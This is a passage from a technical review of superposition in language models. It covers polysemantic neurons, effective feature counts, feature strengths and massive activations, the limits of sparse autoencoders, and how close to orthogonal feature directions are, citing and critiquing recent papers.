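4. Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, the overlap is positive, and training shrinks one or both weights until the features no longer share the neuron.
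5. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes the interference. Nothing in the loss separates the features, so the neuron ends up representing one with +1 and the other with −1.

With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of sharing a winning neuron and a one-half chance of having opposite signs there, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. Such collisions become rare only when m is of the order of n², so preventing them by adding neurons takes many more neurons than features.

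The two features on a shared neuron have an overlap of −1, and a ReLU recovers both, so they are in superposition in the weak sense. But the layer has more neurons than features. So even if we correctly identify superposition in a particular neuron, we can't tell from that whether the number of features, n, exceeds the number of dimensions, m.

It is unknown how much of the polysemanticity in real networks arises this way. In the small model, two features never occur together, and one reader of the report predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, perhaps disappear, if features often did. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features seldom coincide. They also noted that few networks are trained with such a penalty on activations, but in the published version they found that noise in the neurons can have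 the same effect as the penalty.

Some apparent polysemanticity may not involve unrelated features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may activate the same neuron because they share a word form, as the two senses of "bank" do. Researchers can also see patterns where there are none. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions looked coherent about as often as the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons.

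### A feature count based on entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure the number of features per neuron without a list of features. They train an SAE on a layer and compute each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs. The "effective" number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

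If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100. If one latent has half the total and the other 99 split the rest equally, F is about 20. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to avoid interference. They call F/m, the number of effective features per neuron, the degree of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The SAE-based values correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the toy models' weights. This suggests that the method can rank networks by their degree of superposition, but a high correlation does not show that the absolute numbers are right. In another test, on a network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing with the dictionary, and with a very strong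 one the features disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings and warn that changing the settings shifts all the counts.

By the same measure, small transformers that reverse or sort sequences never went above one effective feature per neuron, even when the researchers compressed them. They settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, and narrowing them further damaged performance. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such tasks lack the sparsity that superposition needs.

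For one early MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the paper reports about 21,000 active latents and 5,600 effective features in its text, but a figure caption gives 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio fits the 512 dimensions of the model's activation vectors, not the 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. The text's figure of 5,600 would be about 11 times the 512 dimensions.

Both ratios are well above 1, but the formula for F doesn't include the feature directions or any measure of recovery, so F/m can exceed 1 without superposition. Suppose a layer has m independent quantities on m orthogonal axes, each positive as often as negative. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two for every axis, and F/m is 2. F/m could also be below 1 in a layer that has thousands of rare features in superposition, because F gives little weight to rare latents. Rare features are the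 ones that superposition theory expects to share dimensions.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A dense model computes every neuron on every input, so giving each feature its own neuron takes a lot of compute. If only active neurons use compute, a model can replace one polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without using more compute, which reduces the benefit of having features share neurons.

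*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea in toy autoencoders, not language models. The dense model compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. The mixture-of-experts models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1, and used only 4 or 5 dimensions on any input. The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts rose. The dense model also had the lowest reconstruction error, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

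These results agree with the prediction, with some reservations. To average over experts, the researchers weight each one by a quantity they describe both as its probability of being used and as its average share of the output. The two differ when several experts are active. If the weight is the average share of the output, the formula would understate the features per dimension of the mixtures with 10 and 20 experts. The mixture with four experts uses one at a time, so it does not have this problem.

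Chaudhari and colleagues also compared models with equal numbers of active parameters, which is closer to the original argument about compute. Experts again tended to have less superposition than dense models, but these models had only two or three features. In all the experiments, the router receives the uncompressed feature values. In a language model, the router receives activations in which features may already interfere, so it might not separate them as well.

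### How close a direct count is

None of these studies lists more than m features in a hidden layer of a trained language model and recovers them all with one decoder. Tokens come closest to a suitable list. The tokenizer fixes their number, and they outnumber the dimensions in the output matrices that Liu and colleagues studied, but those matrices are only the last step of a model. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features, but even their smallest model has 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer.

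The list of compound words could probably be extended past 2,048, since the researchers chose their 21 from the thousand most common word pairs in their data. A longer list would still be weak evidence, because only one compound word can be present at any given token, like the people in the 23-neuron example. Convincing evidence would require finding more than m properties that can be present together and showing that the model's later layers use them.

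## Do feature directions have equal length?

The number of features a layer can usefully hold depends partly on how much they differ in size, because one strong feature can obscure many weak ones. Most theorems about superposition assume that every feature direction has length 1, which avoids this problem. By itself, this assumption is only a convention, since f_i w_i = (f_i / c)(c w_i) for any positive number c.

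The unit-length convention becomes a claim about networks when a theorem also restricts the feature values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only the values 0 and 1, which rules out small nonzero values that a readout could easily miss. With unit-length directions, every active feature then adds a vector of the same length to h. Other theorems let the values vary within a common range, such as −1 to 1, but they permit the same error for every feature, so they guarantee little about a feature that is always weaker than that error.

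Feature i's contribution to h has length f_i‖w_i‖, which we can call the feature's strength. Rescaling does not change this strength, so the question that matters is whether active features have roughly equal strengths.

### The effect of unequal strengths

In the example layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the Welch bound implies that the largest overlap between two features is at least 0.0156. Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.0156 and one is 50 times stronger. When both are active, the strong feature adds 50 × 0.0156 = 0.78 to the weak one's reading, which should be 1. The weak feature changes the strong one's reading by only about 0.03 percent.

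Fifty features of ordinary strength add 0.78 only in the worst case, and typically about 0.11. A single strong feature has nothing to cancel against, so its typical interference is already about 0.78. More generally, if the active features have strengths s_j and random directions, typical interference is

√(Σ_j s_j² / m).

Interference depends on the sum of the features' squared strengths, so one feature of strength 50 causes as much interference as 25 features of strength 10, or 2,500 features of strength 1.

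Worst-case guarantees also require more width when some features are weaker than others. The coin-tossing construction that Garg and colleagues used needs a width proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Detecting a feature with a fiftieth of the usual strength requires an error 50 times smaller, and therefore 2,500 times the width.

A network can avoid most of this harm if only a few directions are very strong. A weak feature's readout vector can be at right angles to a strong direction, which removes the interference. At an overlap of 0.0156, the weak feature loses only 0.02 percent of its signal this way. If the strong feature has the same value on every input, a bias can also subtract its effect. Neither method works for thousands of strong features that are each active on only some inputs, so the harm depends on whether the inequality comes from a few extreme directions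 or from a broad spread of lengths.

### Length in toy models

In the toy model, the data fix the scale of the feature values. Elhage and colleagues use the length of a feature's direction to judge whether the network represents that feature, and they use the sum of all squared lengths as a rough count of the features represented.

Differences in importance can make these lengths unequal. For inputs with one active feature of value 1, and with the biases set to zero, their loss becomes

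L = Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(⟨w_i, w_j⟩)².

The second sum weights each positive overlap by the importance of the feature it interferes with. Suppose two directions stay 72 degrees apart and one feature is ten times as important as the other. The loss is then lowest when the squared lengths are 0.97 and 0.49, so the network outputs the less important feature at about half its true value. Shortening that direction reduces interference with the more important feature and adds little to the loss. If the two directions were opposite, the ReLU would remove the interference and both lengths could be 1, regardless of the features' importance.

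Prieto and colleagues give a different reason why lengths might fall below 1. If a network filters out interference with a ReLU, each feature's reading must come from its own direction, which requires ‖w_i‖² ≈ 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n. If the features are strongly correlated, the network can instead project them onto the m directions in which they vary most. WᵀW is then a projection matrix, with m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The squared lengths add up to the sum of these eigenvalues, which is only m.

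Weight decay, a standard training method that continually shrinks the weights, favours the projection because its total squared length is smaller. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length falls from about 1 to 0.1. In experiments on which words occur in passages of text, Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement more often in models trained with weight decay.

A feature can be well represented in such a network even if its direction is short. When the data lie within the m-dimensional subspace, the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i. If the squared length is 0.1, the feature's own direction supplies a tenth of the correct reading and correlated features supply the rest. Length therefore measures how fully the network represents a feature only when other features don't help to reconstruct it.

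Comparing n with m also assumes that the same matrix writes and reads the features. A language model can pair a short feature direction with a long readout vector, so the direction's length alone is not enough to determine which arrangement the model uses.

### The lengths of token vectors

Token vectors are a good place to measure length because a token is either present or absent at a position, so its value is 1 or 0. Besides its embedding matrix, a language model has an output matrix for scoring each possible next token. In some models, called "tied", the two are the same matrix.

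*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied version, most input vectors had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. This is weak evidence for the equal-length assumption, because those vectors had barely moved from their random starting points. The output vectors and the tied vectors had changed much more. Their lengths increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and decreased beyond that.

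Other measurements mostly find that rare tokens have longer vectors. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of the entries in its embedding. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, tokens the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer output vectors. The OLMo measurements, which come from early in training, agree with these results for common tokens but not for rare ones.

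The differences in length may reflect how informative each word is. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) measures an embedding's length as its distance from a reference embedding, the one whose predicted word distribution is least distinctive. In RoBERTa and Llama 2, the square of this distance grew roughly in proportion to how much the embedding's predicted distribution differed from that of the reference.

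However, token vectors can differ in length even when all features have equal length. If one token's vector is the sum of four orthogonal feature vectors of length 1 and another token's vector is just one such feature vector, their lengths are 2 and 1.

### Growth from layer to layer

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum of activations called the residual stream. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of this sum grows by about 4.5 percent per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. If an early layer writes a feature and later layers don't change it, the feature keeps its strength while the residual stream becomes about eight times as long.

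A simple calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests why later layers might write stronger features. If L layers have each added an independent random vector of length 1, their sum has a typical length of √L. To overwrite that sum, the next layer must write a vector of about the same length. The post on GPT2-XL favours a related explanation, that it is easier for later layers to write larger features than to cancel old ones.

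However, the pattern varies with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. Growth also depends on the architecture. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the running sum of outputs by the square root of their number. If the outputs are independent and equally large, the result stays about the same size at every depth.

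### Massive activations

The most extreme inequality comes from a few coordinates of the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these appeared in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values stayed nearly constant whatever the input.

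*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In all seven models tested, more than 98 percent of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first in a text, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. If a massive activation counts as a feature, it means roughly "this is the first token", and it is far stronger than other features.

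They also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see what controls the size of these values. The table shows the largest activation in each model and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Training set-up | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with weight decay | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 9.8 |
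| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 153 | 10.0 |

Models can therefore predict text equally well without such large values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* by McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) also reports smaller massive activations with more weight decay. In its training runs, their peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight-decay coefficient, so four times as much decay roughly halved the peak. Different random seeds produced massive activations in different coordinates.

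Massive activations can dominate statistics for a whole layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced that direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 99.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. The inequality in the Llama model was therefore mostly confined to the first position, where it could not disturb readings at other positions. Which positions were measured may also explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of only 30 to 40 for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

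### What normalisation corrects

In most current language models, each block normalises the residual stream before reading it. A common method, RMSNorm, replaces h with

√m · h / ‖h‖,

which always has length √m. Many models then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. This step corrects differences in total length between layers and between tokens. It does not make features equally strong, because it divides all of them by the same number.

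Suppose 50 features of strength 1 are active in 4,096 dimensions, with nearly orthogonal directions. The length of h is about 7.1, and after normalisation each feature has strength 9.1. If a feature of strength 50 is also active, the length of h is about 50.5, and normalisation gives the strong feature strength 63 and each of the others 1.3. The ratio is still 50 to 1, but the others are about a seventh as strong as they were without the strong feature. A fixed threshold of 4.5 in the next block would therefore detect them only when the strong feature is inactive.

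Massive activations produce an extreme version of this effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalisation makes the vectors of tokens with massive activations almost identical, with cosine similarities close to 1, because it shrinks their other coordinates to almost nothing. The learned constants can reduce a massive coordinate, but they cannot separately adjust features that share the same coordinates.

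### What sparse autoencoders can measure

An SAE whose dictionary vectors all have length 1 cannot show whether feature directions have equal length, because any difference in length is absorbed into the latent values z_j. Bricken and colleagues needed the constraint only to stop training from lowering the sparsity penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate.

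Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later dropped the constraint and replaced the penalty on z_j with a penalty on z_j‖d_j‖, which it called probably the most important change to the method. Scaling z_j down and d_j up by the same factor now changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so it no longer lowers the loss. But the loss also no longer determines the vectors' lengths, so unequal lengths in such a dictionary would not be evidence that the model's feature directions differ in length. After training, the researchers rescaled every vector to length 1 without changing the SAE's output. Some later work still fixes the vectors at unit length during training, for example *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

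With either method, the strength of a latent's contribution, z_j‖d_j‖, is meaningful and varies. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports the average squared value of each latent in an SAE with a fixed number of active latents. The logarithms of these averages were somewhat closer to a Laplace distribution than to a normal distribution, which has fewer extreme values. This suggests that strengths vary widely, but the average includes inputs on which the latent is inactive, so it depends on both strength and frequency. A latent that is active 100 times as often as another can have the same average with a tenth of the strength.

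SAEs also tend to miss weak features. Suppose only one feature is active, with strength s, and a latent points in exactly its direction. If the latent's activation is z, the SAE's loss is (s − z)² + λz, where λ sets the size of the sparsity penalty. The loss is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2, so the penalty reduces stronger features by λ/2 and removes weaker ones. An SAE that instead keeps a fixed number of latents active avoids this reduction, but it still lowers its loss most by reconstructing strong features.

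Very strong directions cause another problem for SAEs of this second kind. To reconstruct a vector of length 100, an SAE can use one latent in the same direction with value 100, or two latents at 60 degrees to it, one on each side, each with value 100. The sideways parts of the pair cancel, so both solutions are exact. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often split the dominant direction among many such latents, and that which latents they used depended on the random seed. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another training run. Adding a small penalty on the latent values, which favours the single aligned latent, raised the share of matching latents from 6 to 95 percent.

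Because the dominant direction accounts for most of the variance, an SAE can also explain nearly all of the total while reconstructing everything else poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside that direction.

Tests on synthetic data may not reveal how well SAEs handle features of unequal strength. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 known features. The base probability that a feature is active varies by a factor of 800, but the average strengths assigned to the features range only from 4.0 to 5.0, before an adjustment that makes specific features depend on more general ones. A good score would therefore not show that an SAE can find a feature 50 times weaker than its neighbours.

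## How close to orthogonal are feature directions?

The interference between two features depends on their strengths and the angle between their directions. Elhage and colleagues describe features in superposition as "almost-orthogonal directions", but in their toy models, features that share dimensions are often far from orthogonal.

### Shapes in toy models

When the toy model represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions tend to form regular shapes. Two features may point in opposite directions along one line, which is called an antipodal pair. Three may form a triangle in a plane, and four may form a tetrahedron in three dimensions. One number, the feature capacity, makes these shapes comparable:

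C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others, and it falls as overlaps grow. If all directions have length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 plus the sum of the squared overlaps with the other features.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
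| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 2 × 1/4) = 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31, twice; −0.81, twice | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 3 × 1/9) = 3/4 |

In every row, the features' capacities add up to the number of dimensions. They can never add up to more, a result that Shi and colleagues credit to Scherlis and colleagues. To see why, let S = WWᵀ and suppose the directions span all m dimensions. The denominator of C_i is then w_iᵀSw_i, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C_i ≤ w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i. Summing the right-hand side over all features gives the trace of S⁻¹S, which is m. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i is also the R² of the best linear readout of feature i. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity and a linear R² of one half.

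Larger toy models often arrange their feature directions into several shapes, each in a subspace orthogonal to the others. Most pairs of features then don't overlap, but a few overlap very strongly. Most of these large overlaps are negative, so a ReLU can remove the interference they cause when only one feature is active. Capacity doesn't reflect this advantage because it is computed from squared overlaps, which are the same for −0.8 and 0.8.

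The shapes also depend on the details of the model. With a quadratic loss, the best arrangement can be one large block of overlapping features instead of the small polytopes that form in the ReLU model. Correlated features can form clusters or rings. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Tom McGrath calculated that two important features in one dimension can end up with the same direction if both are active often enough. The network then outputs roughly the average of their two values for each feature. Elhage and colleagues treat their detailed list of shapes as tentative.

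### Average and largest overlaps

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents 8,192 features as 4,096 antipodal pairs. Each direction has an overlap of −1 with one other direction and 0 with the remaining 8,190. The mean squared overlap is 1/8,191, the smallest value that Welch's bound allows, but the coherence, or largest absolute overlap, is 1, the highest possible value. The arrangement still works perfectly with a ReLU if opposite features never occur together.

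The theorems' worst-case bound of k times the coherence depends on the largest overlap. The typical interference of √(k/m) depends on the mean squared overlap, if the overlaps are unrelated to which features are active together.

Any measured overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap between random directions, which is typically 1/√m in m dimensions, or 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small and 0.011 in 8,192 dimensions. The largest overlap in a random set is much higher, about 0.22 among 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions. An untrained network already has nearly orthogonal directions, so near-orthogonality alone is not evidence that training produced it. A total feature capacity near the maximum is not evidence of training either, because the capacities of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions add up to about 4,079, or 99.6 percent of the maximum.

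### Orthogonality without meaning

A dispute over how language models represent categories shows how easily this baseline can mislead. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of a concept direction to categories such as "animal". They derived that the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They also predicted that the vectors for the members of a category should form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They tested both predictions on Gemma and Llama 3 models, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

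Their orthogonality is not the ordinary kind. They first whiten the token vectors in the model's output matrix. This means subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where γ(y) is the output vector of token y.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on concepts that should not show this geometry. They expected joy and sadness to point in roughly opposite directions, but the two were nearly orthogonal, much like the animal hierarchy. Five nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated objects, also produced orthogonal vectors and polytopes. The real animal categories did too when a random, untrained output matrix replaced the model's own.

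Golechha and colleagues explain this with an example. If a model has at least as many dimensions (m) as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal. Three of these tokens might have vectors a, b and c of length 1. If we put them in an invented category and use their average, v = (a + b + c)/3, as its vector, then ⟨v, a⟩ and ⟨v, v⟩ are both 1/3, so v is orthogonal to a − v. This holds for any three tokens, whether or not they have anything in common. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the relation holds only approximately, with errors of about 1/√m. For the Gemma model in the test, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022. The overlaps would show that a model had learned the hierarchy only if they were clearly smaller than this.

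The polytopes are equally uninformative. A few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form the corners of a polytope, because one of them is very unlikely to lie inside the shape formed by the others.

The critique removes most of the support that these measurements gave the theorem of Park and colleagues, though it does not refute the theorem. Also, two directions can be orthogonal after whitening and still be far from orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. If Σ is the covariance matrix, the whitened inner product of two concept vectors w_i and w_j is ⟨Σ⁻¹w_i, w_j⟩, which amounts to reading feature i along Σ⁻¹w_i instead of w_i.

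### Overlaps between token vectors

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured ordinary cosine similarities between the input vectors of tokens in dozens of open models. The models fell into two groups. In one, the similarities clustered tightly around zero, with a longer tail on the positive side. Many pairs in this tail were variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and others were related in meaning.

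Guha summarises each distribution by its mean plus two standard deviations. This value is below 0.1 for every model in this group, and about 0.09 or less for most. Random directions would give 2/√m, which is 0.031 in 4,096 dimensions, so a model of that width with a value of 0.09 has more overlap than chance, though still not much. Part of the near-orthogonality may be left over from initialisation, as it probably was for the barely trained input vectors of the untied OLMo-1B.

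Guha treats this summary value as the overlap that a model tolerates and uses it to estimate how many directions would fit. But the value is not the coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two directions. If the similarities are normally distributed, about 2 percent of pairs exceed the value, or about 28 million pairs in a vocabulary of 50,000.

In the other group of models, the average similarity is between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of these models use one matrix for both input and output. Their token vectors may share one large component, as in the construction of Garg and colleagues, where a linear readout can still tell the directions apart. The high similarity therefore doesn't establish Guha's conclusion that the vectors are too similar to serve as distinguishable directions and that these models don't use superposition for them. Subtracting the average vector before measuring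 would show whether a model's token vectors are still similar without the shared component.

### Overlap and the scaling of loss

A language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls smoothly as the model grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that overlap between features causes much of this pattern.

In a version of the toy model where some features occur more often than others, changing the weight decay changed how many features received a direction. With strong weight decay, a network of width m represented roughly the m most frequent features and ignored the rest. Its loss then depended on how often the ignored features occurred, so how the loss fell with width depended on the data. With negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every direction towards 1, the network represented all the features, and the remaining error came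 mainly from overlaps between their directions. Since squared overlaps average about 1/m, the loss should be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it.

The prediction held in the toy model for three quite different frequency distributions. Fitting a loss proportional to 1/m^a gave values of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for a. The loss rose in proportion to the number of features active at once, but the exponent did not change. The prediction failed when frequencies fell very steeply. When the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above about 1.5, the exponent was closer to 2(α − 1).

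These networks had up to about m²/2 frequent features, whose directions were slightly longer than 1. Their mean squared overlap matched the Welch minimum, and for most frequency distributions their overlaps were more uniform than those of random directions. Training had therefore done more than preserve a random arrangement. Rare features, which an average over the frequent ones would leave out, had shorter directions and larger overlaps, with mean squared values near 1 in some networks.

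Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. They report three main results:

- Every token's row has a length above zero, and the average length hardly depends on the model's width. As there are far more tokens than dimensions, they conclude that the models are in strong superposition.
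- After they scaled all rows to length 1, the mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m. The data were noisy, and they did not fit a line.
- They fitted the models' losses on four collections of text with the formula C/m^a plus a constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The best value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, a separate family, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

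The value 0.91 thus describes how loss changes with width, not how overlap does.

The first two results would also hold for random matrices, since an untrained output matrix has no rows of length zero and its mean squared overlap is 1/m. Nonzero length also doesn't show that a decoder can recover the tokens from an activation vector. The 1/m pattern cannot hold for every model. An average cosine of 0.1, the low end of Guha's second group, implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.01, which is 41 times 1/m in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

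The model scores a token by taking the inner product of the final activation vector with that token's row of the output matrix, so the rows are readout vectors. To relate overlap to loss, Liu and colleagues also assume that the model predicts a token by producing an activation vector pointing exactly along that token's row. If the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is then proportional to the sum of squared overlaps. This relationship need not hold if the model writes and reads along different vectors.

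An exponent near 1 is some evidence for this explanation but does not rule out others. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, in which many parts of a network do the same task and their independent errors average out. Width and depth also grow together in the models they studied, so the fit cannot separate the two effects. They acknowledge that the transformer layers must contribute to the loss and suggest that this contribution might shrink at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues regard the mechanism as unproven and suggest testing whether interference predicts the change in loss when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics.

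The measurements also cover only the output matrix, so they provide no evidence about overlaps in the middle layers, where most of the features that interest researchers would be.

### Related features in the middle layers

Studies of hidden layers have found that the overlaps between feature directions clearly differ from random ones. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that tend to be active together also have dictionary vectors that are close together, far more often than random geometry would predict. For example, latents for mathematics and code formed their own region.

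They also measured how evenly the dictionary vectors spread over the m available dimensions. The eigenvalues of the matrix of all overlaps fell off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers, whereas an even spread would give m equal nonzero eigenvalues. Unequal eigenvalues raise the mean squared overlap above its minimum (this follows from the argument behind Welch's bound), so the mean squared overlap in the middle layers is probably higher than 1/m. Feature splitting may account for some of the clustering.

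Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used labelled properties instead of SAEs. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposites. For each pair, they subtracted the model's average activation for one word from that for the other, then averaged the ten differences. They compared these axes with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same 32 scales.

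In layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between two axes closely followed the correlation between people's ratings on the corresponding scales. For example, if people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the axes for beauty and softness point in similar directions. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one. If the axes were orthogonal, the share would be about 9 percent. If the axes have equal length, these shares imply a typical cosine similarity, ignoring sign, of at least 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. For random directions, the typical values would be 0.018 and 0.011.

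The overlaps also affected the models' behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one axis to the activations at a word such as "piano" and asked the model to choose between two opposites from a different scale. The more the two axes overlapped, the more the answer shifted. If later layers read each property along a vector chosen to cancel the overlap, the answer should not shift. The shifts were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the shifts on the intended scale.

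Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that models do not keep important features orthogonal, but use overlap to represent how features are related. Each axis could also be the sum of a general feature for "good" and a more specific feature for beauty or softness, which would fit the same data. The axes would then overlap, and steering along one would affect the others, even if all of these smaller features were orthogonal. The study therefore shows that properties with everyday names overlap, but it can't show that the smallest features do.

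### Overlaps that different models share

Overlap between related properties is easy to understand. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked instead for pairs of SAE latents that overlap strongly but seem unrelated. They used SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. A language model wrote a short description of each latent, and an embedding model scored how similar the descriptions were.

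They collected 459,229 pairs of latents with an overlap above 0.4 and little similarity in meaning, for which both small models had a matching pair. Random directions in 512 or 768 dimensions would almost never overlap that much. At least one of two language models acting as judges found a plausible connection for 27.7 percent of the pairs. In a separate test, a judge compared an overlapping pair with one whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose overlap was much smaller. It picked the overlapping pair as more related 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Descriptions of latents therefore miss some of the connections, but most of these overlaps have no obvious explanation.

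If features overlapped only by chance, the same features would rarely overlap in two separately trained models. Gong and colleagues therefore argue that polysemantic neurons are not accidents of training. Both models learned from large amounts of text, so associations in the text that nobody has named could produce the same overlaps in each. The SAEs could also have produced some of the pairs, because latents that split one dominant direction between them would overlap strongly regardless of their descriptions.

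Gong and colleagues next tested whether the pattern extends to larger models. They chose a type of target, such as place names, and found latents in the small models that overlapped with it despite seeming unrelated. They then added text that strongly activates those latents to the start of a prompt and checked whether words of the target type rose into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. The table shows how often this happened.

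| Target | Model | Text for the target itself | Text for strongly overlapping latents | Text for weakly overlapping latents | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Places | Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Places | Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0% | 31.9% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 48.4% | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
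| Numbers | Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
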